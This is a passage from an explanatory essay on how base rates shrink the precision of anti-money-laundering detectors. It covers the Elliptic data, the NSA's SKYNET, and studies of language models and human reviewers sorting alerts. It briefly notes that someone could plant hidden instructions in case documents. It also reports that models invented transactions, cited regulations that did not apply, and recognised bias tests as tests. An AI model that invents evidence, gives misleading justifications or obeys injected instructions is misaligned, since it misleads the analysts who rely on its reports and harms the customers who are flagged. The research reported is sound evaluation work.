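Test sets usually contain a far higher share of criminals than the population does. Many studies use a set of Bitcoin transactions released by Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) reports that 4,545 of the 46,564 labelled transactions, or 9.8%, are illicit. Tests on the labelled transactions leave out the rest, about three-quarters of the set, which have no label because Elliptic couldn't reliably tell who had sent them.

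Precision from such a test doesn't carry over to a bank's customers. Suppose a balanced test set has 1,000 launderers and 1,000 innocent people, and the software flags 900 of the launderers and ten of the innocent people. Its precision is 900 out of 910, or 98.9%. To convert that to another base rate, one rescales the odds:

*odds that a live flag is correct = odds in the test × (odds before the flag in the population ÷ odds before the flag in the test)*

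A balanced test starts at even odds, and the odds that a flag in this test is correct are 90 to 1. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula therefore gives a precision of 0.9%. This matches the running example, which has the same error rates.

| Share of launderers | Precision of the same software |
|---:|---:|
| 1 in 2 (the balanced test) | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
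| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) checked this correction against real outcomes, though from a stock market rather than a bank. The researchers ran a detector that used sudden price moves to identify the times of US economic announcements. They tested it on three lists of candidate dates. Every date on the first list had a real announcement, as did 82% of those on the second and about 10% of those on the third. The detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18% respectively. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of about 95% for the third list, whereas the formula predicted 17.7%. That prediction used the sensitivity measured on the third list, which a forecaster wouldn't have. With the average sensitivity from the other two lists, the formula gives about 20%, still close to the measured 18%.

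The correction needs a good estimate of the false-positive rate, and a balanced test has too few innocent people to provide one. If the software flagged none of the 1,000 innocent people, its precision in the test would be 100%, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 50 million account holders, that rate would mean 150,000 false flags and a precision of about 3%.

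The innocent people in the test also have to resemble those in the population, so a false-positive rate measured on customers who had triggered alerts doesn't apply to everyone else.

### What accuracy and the ROC curve hide

In the balanced test above, the software classifies 94.5% of people correctly. When one person in 10,000 is a launderer, its accuracy rises to 99.0%, but its precision falls from 98.9% to 0.9%. Accuracy rises because nearly everyone is innocent at that rate, and the software is better at clearing innocent people than at catching launderers.

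When cases are rare, an ROC curve can hide large differences in precision. Its horizontal axis runs from a false-positive rate of 0% to 100%, but only the lowest rates matter then. Suppose two detectors both catch 90% of launderers, one at a false-positive rate of 0.01% and the other at 1%. If their curves are otherwise the same, the areas under them differ by less than 0.01, and the curves would be hard to tell apart on a printed graph. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 47% of the people flagged by the first detector are launderers, compared with 0.9% for the second.

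Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend a graph of precision against sensitivity instead of the ROC curve. The areas under the two curves can differ widely for the same detector. *Packet2Vec* (2020) describes a detector of malicious network traffic with an area under the ROC curve of 0.996, where 1 is perfect, but an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.604. At a setting that found 98.8% of the malicious traffic, about 94% of its flags were false.

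Researchers who know about the base-rate fallacy can still underestimate how many false positives their detector will produce. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) explains the fallacy, then reports that the authors' detector of malicious computer commands produced far more false positives than they expected, and that they only later worked out why.

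A precision-recall curve from a balanced test would be as misleading as any other precision figure from that test. The curve has to use the base rate of the population the software will search.

### Synthetic launderers

Researchers who can't get bank records often generate synthetic ones. A large advantage of synthetic data is that the researcher knows who all the launderers are and can count the ones a detector missed. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) also simulates the gaps in a bank's knowledge. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments in its data receive a confirmed label, and payments designed to evade detection are about half as likely as the others to receive one. *KONTOGRAPH* acknowledges that this biases its ranking of models. A model that was good at catching careful launderers would be underrated.

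The designer of a synthetic dataset chooses its base rate. *Tide* (2026) describes a generator that creates the fraud first and then scales the legitimate payments to reach a chosen ratio. The 1.09 million transactions in *AMLNet* (2025) include 1,745 cases of laundering, or 0.16%. The paper's detector found 97% of these cases, and 84% of the transactions it flagged were laundering. If only 1 in 10,000 transactions were laundering, the same detection and false positive rates would reduce that 84% to about 25%.

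A bigger doubt about AMLNet is that the same researchers made up the laundering schemes and built the detector. KONTOGRAPH raises this doubt about its own results too, since invented schemes may be easier to tell apart from normal payments than real ones are. A detector that misses simple invented schemes will probably miss real ones, but catching the invented ones is only weak evidence that it would work in a bank.

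Such tests can also be small. The KONTOGRAPH test data contain 44 confirmed criminal payments. A detector that found 40 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 91%, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

### Information from the future, and criminals who adapt

A model will do too well in a test if it had information that it wouldn't have in live use, which is known as leakage. Suppose the developer splits transactions between training and test data at random. The nurse's incoming $60,000 might land in the training data and her outgoing $55,000 in the test data, and the model could then score well by recognising her account. Splitting the data by date prevents some of this, but leakage can still occur in models that use payment networks, because a map of who pays whom can connect an early account to later events. *TRACK* (2026) builds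 a separate map for each period and chooses its alert threshold without using data from the test period.

The bank study found and measured leakage in its own test. One set of inputs recorded how close an account was to others already known to be suspicious. These inputs raised sensitivity by 13.4 percentage points when the test assumed that the bank learned every outcome by the next day. Real investigations take longer, and with a seven-day delay the gain was at most 6.4 points. The main result still holds, because counting each account's counterparties, which requires no past outcomes, added 11.6 points to a starting level of nearly 80%.

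Training a model on earlier cases and testing it on later ones can also show how quickly its performance declines. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) trained a model on the early Elliptic transactions and tested it on two later periods. Average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, was 0.925 in the first period and 0.537 in the second. Part of the drop came from the base rate, since illicit transactions fell from 8.6% to 4.6% of the total. But the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also fell from 0.977 to 0.853, so the model had become worse at distinguishing illicit transactions from licit ones.

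Criminals also react to the detector. Jensen and Iosifidis cite launderers who split up their cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A test on past cases can't show how criminals would react to a model that didn't exist at the time, however carefully the developer handles the dates.

### SKYNET

The NSA also tested SKYNET on past cases, and its slides from June 2012 appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The agency had records of about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan, and it knew of seven that al-Qaeda couriers used. It wanted to find other phones with similar patterns of movement and calls.

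The analysts trained a model to distinguish six couriers' phones from random Pakistani phones, then checked how highly it scored a seventh courier's phone. They repeated this so that each of the seven was left out of training once. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones whose users they assumed were innocent. They then added training examples from intelligence reports that mentioned couriers. Both false-positive rates in the table are for a threshold at which the model missed half of the couriers.

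| Training examples | False-positive rate | False flags among 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

These rates are far lower than the 1% in the running example. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) says that 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. Precision depends on how many couriers there were. Nobody outside the agency knows that number, and the agency may not have known it either. If there were 100, the better model would flag 50 of them and 4,400 innocent people, a precision of 1.1%. If there were 1,000, precision would be about 10%.

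The statistician Patrick Ball, of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought the test was nearly worthless. He told SC Magazine that the algorithm was good but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. The small number of cases supports his view. A model that finds four of seven couriers could have a true sensitivity of anything from 18% to 90%. The rate of 0.008% is also uncertain, because it amounts to eight phones out of 100,000, and chance alone could have halved or doubled that number.

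In Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Ball also objected that the result would mean nothing if the NSA had trained and tested the model on the same records. The NSA did hold back the couriers' phones from training, but it isn't clear from the slides whether it also held back the random phones. If it didn't, the model had already been trained to treat those phones as innocent, and the true false-positive rate would be higher than either figure.

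The analysts kept only those phones from intelligence reports that had "interesting" travel patterns. If they also used these phones as test cases, the improvement is partly circular, because the model was designed to detect unusual travel.

The NSA took the 21 phones already under surveillance as a sign that its model was working. According to the slides published by the ACLU, a random selection of 500 phones would have included 0.64 phones under surveillance on average, so the model was clearly doing better than chance. But this comparison measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, much as a bank's test measures agreement with its staff.

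The highest-scoring phone that travelled between Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. The slides call him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept (2015). He seems to have been on a terrorist watch list before SKYNET flagged him, so by the agency's own labels, flagging him was correct. If he was telling the truth, he was a false positive. More phone records would not have corrected the mistake, because his job required him to travel and meet people much as a courier would.

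It is not publicly known how the NSA used the results, and the agency declined to answer The Intercept's questions about it. Former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and some press reports linked SKYNET to drone strikes in Pakistan. Popular Science cites a count of 3,994 people killed in those strikes since 2004. That is far fewer than 99,000, so the government can't have treated every match as a target. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that analysts combined such results with other intelligence, but this is an outsider's inference.

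## Tests of language models that sort alerts

The bank and NSA models in the previous section used numbers such as payment amounts and call counts, and learned from labelled examples. A language model can read the whole case file, including letters and staff notes, and write a recommendation with reasons. Most published tests use synthetic alerts or tasks that only resemble triage.

### From an alert to a written recommendation

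The triage system that Torres and colleagues designed, outlined earlier, is one of the more careful ones. It would handle the alert about the nurse as follows:

1. It gathers her records and summaries of similar past cases, and gives each item an identification number.
2. It searches the bank's policies for passages close in meaning to the alert, such as guidance on money that leaves an account quickly, and prefers the version now in force. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
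3. The language model chooses between dismissing the alert, monitoring the account and escalating the case. It cites an item for each factual claim and lists any missing or contrary evidence.
4. Ordinary software checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match the records. If they don't, the model gets an error message and tries again.
5. The system alters the case and runs the model again. If the model recommended escalation because $55,000 left the account within two days, deleting that payment should affect its answer.

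A good answer for the nurse would list the source of the $60,000 as missing and suggest that an analyst ask her about it.

Conventional detectors use little of the text in a case file. A language model could use a payment reference that mentions an estate, or a branch employee's note that the customer's mother had died. But a launderer can type "inheritance" into a payment reference, and Torres and colleagues warn that someone could hide instructions to the model in a document it will read. The model also writes a fluent rationale for whatever it recommends, while an older detector gives only a score.

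Language models also lower the cost of reading a customer's file. Rules have always been cheap enough to run on everyone, but reading a file used to take an analyst. If each customer's records come to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) and a model costs $1 per million tokens, reading the records of 50 million account holders would cost $250,000. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewing those 500,000 people for ten minutes each would take about 48 employees a full year and cost far more than the computing.

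### Scores on synthetic alerts

Torres and colleagues compared their system with simpler methods. Their main dataset has 20,000 alerts and over 16 million transactions, which a statistical model generated to resemble the records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering schemes among ordinary payments. Where the data had dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%. The table shows how well each method chose alerts to escalate. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one figure that is high only if both are.

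| Method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Conventional classifier | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Graph model, which uses the network of payments | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Full system, with altered-case checks | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The language model alone did worse than a conventional classifier. It received only a summary of the alert and some transactions, whereas the classifier was trained on thousands of labelled alerts. Retrieval gave the language model both policy text and similar past cases, and the study doesn't separate their effects, so some of the rise from 0.41 to 0.59 may have come from the past cases. The other models had such examples from the start.

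The full system does only modestly better than the graph model, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. The paper describes the language models only as a large general-purpose one and a smaller, cheaper one, so it is hard to know how a leading model of late 2026 would compare.

The synthetic data are a bigger limitation. The researchers wrote the policy documents themselves, and software generated the past-case summaries from the same numbers that the other models used. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well a language model reads real letters and notes, and reading them is the main reason to use one.

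Precision would probably also be lower at a real bank. Unless the fixed rules did worse than chance, at most 18% of the test alerts were suspicious. If the share was 15%, the full system escalated about 12% of the innocent alerts. At a bank where 4% of alerts deserve a report, the same error rates would give a precision of 21% instead of 53%. Out of 1,000 alerts, the system would escalate 30 of the 40 suspicious ones and about 113 innocent ones. That would save the staff a lot of work, but ten suspicious cases would not be escalated.

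### Following stolen cryptocurrency

Real records are easier to get for cryptocurrency, because public blockchains such as Ethereum publish every transfer. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents using 24 security incidents between 2018 and 2025 and 5.05 million Ethereum transfers. For each incident, the agent receives an average of 14 transfers known to belong to the crime. It can look up an account's payments, search for transfers and check whether someone swapped one currency for another. After at most 50 rounds of queries, it submits a list of the transfers it classifies as part of the laundering.

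With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the agent's average precision was 81% and its average sensitivity 60%. The averages hide very different results:

| Incident | Laundering transfers | Transfers submitted | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uranium Finance | 45 | 45 | 98% | 98% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 648 | 8% | 94% |
| Bybit | 199,518 | 2,085 | 94% | 1% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 1,800 | 85% | 0.4% |

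In the three largest cases, the agent missed nearly all the laundering transfers because it stopped after seeing less than 2.5% of them. A longer investigation might find many more. In the Bitpoint case, the agent instead added about 600 transfers to its list that were not laundering. Only 0.7% of the transfers in the Bitpoint records were laundering, the lowest share of any case.

On the Bybit case, GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, submitted 52% of the laundering transfers it had seen, while three GPT-5.6 models submitted less than 5% of those they had seen. Precision was similar for all four, at 87–95%.

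These are impressive results for following money from a known theft, but all 24 cases are real crimes, so the test can't show what the agent would do if it started from the nurse's transfers and there was no crime to find. The incidents were also public, and the agent receives the name of the case, so the model may have read about some of them in training.

An investigation of this kind used 1.73 million tokens on average. At the price assumed above, it would cost $1.73 per case, or about $87 million for 50 million people. A leading model would probably cost more.

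### Precision at a 2% base rate

The effect of the base rate is clearest in a test from outside finance. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models on finding made-up references in scientific papers. As with bank alerts, real cases are rare and a flag is an accusation against a particular person, but the researchers, unlike a bank, knew which cases were real.

Of the 1,119 references in their main test set, 54% were made up or wrong. They consider 2% a more realistic share for papers submitted to a conference. The last two columns of the table apply the same error rates to both shares.

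| Model | Made-up references caught | Genuine references flagged | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision of any verifier the researchers had not built themselves, but five out of six of its flags would still be wrong. Its precision was higher because it flagged few references, and it missed more than half of the made-up ones. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, it would produce about 1,050 false flags for every correct one.

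When the models could search databases, they caught more fake references but also flagged more genuine ones. GPT-5.1's catch rate rose from 84% to 97%, and its false-positive rate rose from 41% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate more than tripled, to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database didn't list it, although none of the databases is complete. A bank's agent could make the same mistake if it found no proof of the nurse's inheritance in the bank's files and took that as a sign of laundering.

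Checking every reference with a rule-based program first, and passing only the uncertain ones to a language model, worked much better. The best combination caught 99% of the made-up references and flagged 3.7% of the genuine ones, for a precision of 35% at the 2% base rate. But the researchers developed the program alongside the test, and they treat this result as an upper bound.

The models also tended to treat unfamiliar things as fake. GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of genuine references to papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% in the main test, whose papers were mostly older. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, which had more recent training data, showed almost no increase. They may have handled unfamiliar papers better, or they may have seen these papers in training. If they don't handle unfamiliar papers better, a bank's model could start flagging honest customers whenever a new payment service becomes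 popular.

*Safety-Flag* (2026) found a similar trade-off in content moderation. General-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of harmless items. Four models built for moderation had lower rates, but two of them, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3, missed 50% and 35% of the harmful items.

### Reasons that don't explain the decision

A language model can justify its decision with a convincing reason that is false, or with a true one that did not affect the decision. Naik and colleagues asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 to draft reports from raw case data. The drafts were reasonable for simple cases, but in complex cases the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add information. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

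Those models are old, and checking a model's output helps. In the triage study by Torres and colleagues, 38% of the language model's citations pointed to evidence that didn't exist when it worked alone, compared with 2% in the full system. Even then, the cited evidence failed to support 12% of the sentences. If these errors are independent, a five-sentence rationale has a 47% chance of containing at least one unsupported sentence. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the model adjusted its reasons properly only 76% of the time.

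Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, examined which part of their system for monitoring Bitcoin transactions determines its decisions. Conventional detectors produce risk scores, one language-model agent gathers evidence, another retrieves regulations, and a third model gives a verdict with legal citations. A further check can cancel the verdict if the citations don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to an account with a very high risk score.

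The researchers tested every combination of the components on 120 cases. The fixed rule accounted for about 94% of the system's tendency to flag. Every transaction that the language model flagged by itself was legitimate, and the citation check cancelled most of those flags. An analyst reading the output would see a legal argument for a decision that a one-line rule had made.

They also gave the language model the same evidence twice, changing only the risk score from 0.10 to 0.90. On written cases with clear facts, the higher score raised the share that Llama 3.1 8B flagged by 96 percentage points. The increase was 15 points for the larger Llama 3.1 70B, and a prompt that called the score an uncertain estimate reduced this to 5. On real Bitcoin transactions, whose features are anonymous numbers, all four models tested followed the score every time under the system's normal prompt. Following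 a decent detector is sensible when the rest of the file is unreadable, but a language model that always does so cannot correct the detector's mistakes.

Hiding the score did not fully solve this. The agent that gathered the evidence had received the score and investigated high-scoring transactions differently, so the evidence still revealed much of the score.

Genuine citations also didn't show that the reasoning was sound. When the researchers replaced the relevant regulations with ones that didn't apply, Llama 3.1 70B still flagged at least 97% of the cases that broke the rules. In 103 of 138 flags, it quoted an inapplicable regulation word for word to justify the flag. The software that checked quotations accepted all of these because the text was real. The flags were correct, but a customer who challenged one would be responding to a regulation that didn't apply to the case.

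The audit tested small and medium-sized open models, well behind the leading models of 2026, and the larger ones did better when the facts were readable. The 94% figure applies to one system with one particular rule. The result matters to banks because testing the whole system's accuracy, or how good its explanations sound, would have missed the problem.

### Names, dialects and wording

A bank's model receives customers' names and sometimes their explanations of a payment. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *MortarBench* whether names affect how models read bank statements. They inserted a transfer described only as an "ACH credit" (an ordinary US bank transfer), followed by the sender's name, and asked seven models which deposits could be of foreign origin.

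| Sender's name | Listed as possibly foreign |
|---|---:|
| English | 15.7% |
| Spanish or French | 46.4% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in Latin letters | 52.9% |
| Arabic, Hindi or Chinese, in the original script | 92.4% |

A name is weak evidence about where money came from, since millions of Americans have non-English names. The models were asked which transfers *could* be foreign, so a cautious model might have listed them all, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 never listed the ones with English names. Banks often treat foreign transfers as riskier, so mistaking a domestic transfer for a foreign one could easily lead to an alert.

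The gap narrowed from 58 to 33 percentage points when the researchers had the models rate their confidence in each transaction and kept only the transactions with the top rating. GPT-5.5 then listed none of the personal names as foreign in any language.

Other recent tests found much smaller demographic differences. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The files were identical except for names typical of White, Black, Hispanic or Asian men and women. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference measured. The models nearly always recognised the obvious tests as tests,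 so the researchers also hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality. The study could still have missed small effects, particularly in the lending and medical rankings.

In hiring, newer models also seem to have lost the old bias against Black applicants, and sometimes reversed it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a 2026 audit of 14 models, found that GPT-3.5 called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Every significant gap in the other models favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

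The mortgage result probably differs because the money-laundering question made the name seem relevant. Money-laundering analysts ask whether money came from abroad, while lending officers have no similar question about whether an applicant's name is Black or White. A model that treats names fairly in a hiring test could therefore still treat them unfairly when sorting money-laundering alerts.

Names are also only one clue to who someone is. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models' decisions disfavoured dialect speakers, and more so when the prompt identified them as dialect speakers than when it only included text in dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group had only partly overlapping effects.

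Changes in wording can affect a model's decisions more than changes in a person's identity. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models pairs of cases that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter. Changing names or other demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions, while rewording a case without changing its meaning reversed 5.0% and changing the prestige of a source reversed 5.8%. In finance, rewording reversed 20.4% and changing the source's prestige reversed 22.6%. But the finance cases were investment recommendations, and it isn't obviously wrong to trust a leading bank's analyst more than an anonymous blog.

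Even changing the punctuation or swapping one word for a synonym reversed about 5% of decisions. If a bank's model were that sensitive, 25,000 of 500,000 alerts would depend on trivial details of how someone wrote the file. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B, changed their decisions in only 1.1–1.3% of the pairs.

Basu and Chakraborty also tried having the model only extract the facts and let fixed rules make the decision. This cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's reversals from 5.3% to 0.2%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because that model extracted the facts inconsistently.

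The wording of the prompt also affects the false-positive rate. When Kim and colleagues reworded their prompt in four ways, the same model's rate changed by 10 to 37 percentage points. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a bank could use a published test to choose between models, but it would have to measure the false-positive rate with its own prompt.

### The same case on another day

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can get different answers. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), in which models judged answers to questions, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict in 13.3% of repeated trials at a temperature of one and 2.8% at zero. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict in 7.9% of trials at zero.

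Both of those models are small and old. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran five newer open models five times each at a temperature of zero, and their overall scores barely changed between runs. As with monthly screening, however, the overall score can stay steady even if the system flags different people each time.

*MortarBench* paired each question with two sets of documents, and errors on one set mostly recurred on the other. When Gemini 3.1 Pro got a question wrong with the first set, it got it wrong with the second 76% of the time, compared with 7% when it had got the first right. Toles and colleagues traced some errors to false assumptions that a model applied consistently, such as that all wire transfers are international. Rerunning a model that makes this mistake and taking a majority vote would do little to help a customer who regularly receives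 domestic wires.

Models can also change without the bank doing anything. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same test through the same outside service in May and September 2026, and its false-positive rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. A bank that approved the model in May could have had about twice as many false flags by September.

Software around the model can also fail unnoticed. In the Bitcoin system that Chaughule and colleagues audited, the server had been cutting off long prompts without warning. When they repeated the runs, the model gave no verdict in 70% of cases with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, but always gave one with a limit of 32,000. In the original runs, the fixed rule kept producing flags, so the system still appeared to work.

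### Stated confidence

A bank could let the model close alerts when its stated confidence is high and send the rest to staff, but only if the model is right more often in those cases. The evidence on this is mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing an author's age group. For five of them, stated confidence was either uninformative or misleading about whether the answer was right.

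*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that two gave better confidence estimates than the human tester. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. When a well-calibrated model reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time.

The reference checkers also varied widely in how closely their confidence matched their accuracy. The average gap was about 4–5 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the fewest false positives of the language models. In the mortgage test, rating each transaction from 1 to 5 and keeping only the 5s improved the results of six of the seven models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of transaction questions with at least one false positive fell from 37% to 29%, while the share with a missed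 transaction rose from zero to 3%. Confidence can therefore help sort alerts, but a bank has to check how reliable it is for its own model and task.

### Mistakes that models share

Using a second model to check the first helps much less if both make the same mistakes, as the earlier arithmetic of multi-stage screening showed. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, the copies were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than the 70.2% for a single copy.

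Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means they always move together. The researchers suggest that the models learned from much of the same internet text and then went through similar training.

That correlation probably overstates the problem. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would have the same error on each question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models and on which questions are asked.

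The models' handling of names in the mortgage test is a more direct example of a shared mistake. Four models from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6) each listed all 30 transfers from people with names in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script as possibly foreign. A bank that ran all four and acted only when they agreed would still have flagged all of these transfers.

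## Experiments on the people who review alerts

Companies and agencies often respond to worries about such mistakes by promising that a person checks every flag, and some laws require this check. But people who search for rare things miss many of them, and people who receive a machine's advice often follow it even when it is wrong. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and airports, and very little from banks.

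A court in Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which are rulings against people who have not responded to the claim. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in roughly 55 pages of documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), law students rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment, spending about 14 minutes on each. They found that the court's check had missed defects that should have prevented the judgment in 4% of the cases, and inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount in 10%.

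### Rare targets are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, because "prevalence" is their term for the base rate. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

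The effect also appears among experts doing their own jobs. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital, spreading them over nine months so that only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a single session, where half the mammograms showed cancer.

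| Share of mammograms with cancer | Cancers missed | Healthy cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| About 1% (normal work) | 30% | 20% |
| 50% (test session) | 12% | 27% |

The difference in false flags could be due to chance, but the difference in missed cancers is too large for that. All six radiologists in the test session found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work. The two settings differed in other ways, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap. But radiologists presumably try harder with patients they believe are real, which would have reduced the gap.

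*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a similar experiment with 71 professional airport screeners. Either half the bags or one in eight contained a gun, knife or bomb. When threats were rarer, the screeners found a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. The experimenters had told them how common the threats would be, but the effect developed only over the first 20 minutes or so, as the screeners got used to the actual rate. Telling a bank's analysts how many launderers to expect might therefore make little difference.

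Extremely rare targets may be even harder to find. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. However, players lose little by missing a bomb, and some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise.

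#### Why it happens, and whether it would happen in a bank

When targets are rare, a reviewer could miss more of them because she is worse at telling them apart from harmless things, or because she wants stronger evidence before she calls something a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found strong evidence for the second explanation, but no consistent change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless things.

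Under Bayes' rule, it is rational to want more evidence when cases are rare. Evans and colleagues point out that someone who thinks he has seen a flying saucer probably hasn't. But this caution becomes a problem when a missed case does far more harm than a false alarm, as in cancer screening. Even if an organisation weighed those harms when it set its software's threshold, its reviewers may be applying a different threshold without anyone noticing.

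The effect may be weaker in banks than in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that it was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right, probably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there was nothing to find. Bank analysts rarely learn whether a customer was laundering money. In some experiments without feedback, the effect disappeared or reversed, and people began to count more ambiguous things as targets when real ones became scarce. If bank analysts did the same, they would report more innocent customers, adding to the defensive reports that banks already file.

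Nobody seems to have tested this on analysts. Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis used base rates of 2–5%, which is close to the 4% or so of alerts that lead to a report at large US banks. But they involved searching an image for an object, whereas an analyst reads a file and writes down her reasons. The smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias.

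#### Attempts to reduce the effect

The effect is hard to remove without causing more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of attempts, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that increased the share of rare targets found was inserting short bursts of common targets, with feedback, among the rare ones, and it also increased false alarms. The benefit can outlast the burst, though. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport screeners searched five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. They did better on the fourth set and remained better on the fifth.

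Some misses are slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people searching for rare targets respond faster, and that they catch many of their own errors if they can change an answer. Allowing changes is an easy remedy for someone pressing a button every few seconds. It would probably help less with an analyst who has misunderstood a customer's business.

Airports add fake threats to about 1–4% of the X-ray images that screeners see, both to keep them alert and to measure how many they find. A bank could mix old confirmed cases into its analysts' queue in the same way. It would need a lot of them, because Buser found that an airport needs about 100 fake threats per screener to measure that person's performance even minimally reliably. The planted cases also have to look real. Buser cites a study in which a third of the fake images looked unrealistic, so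 screeners could have recognised them as fakes.

### What counts as alert fatigue

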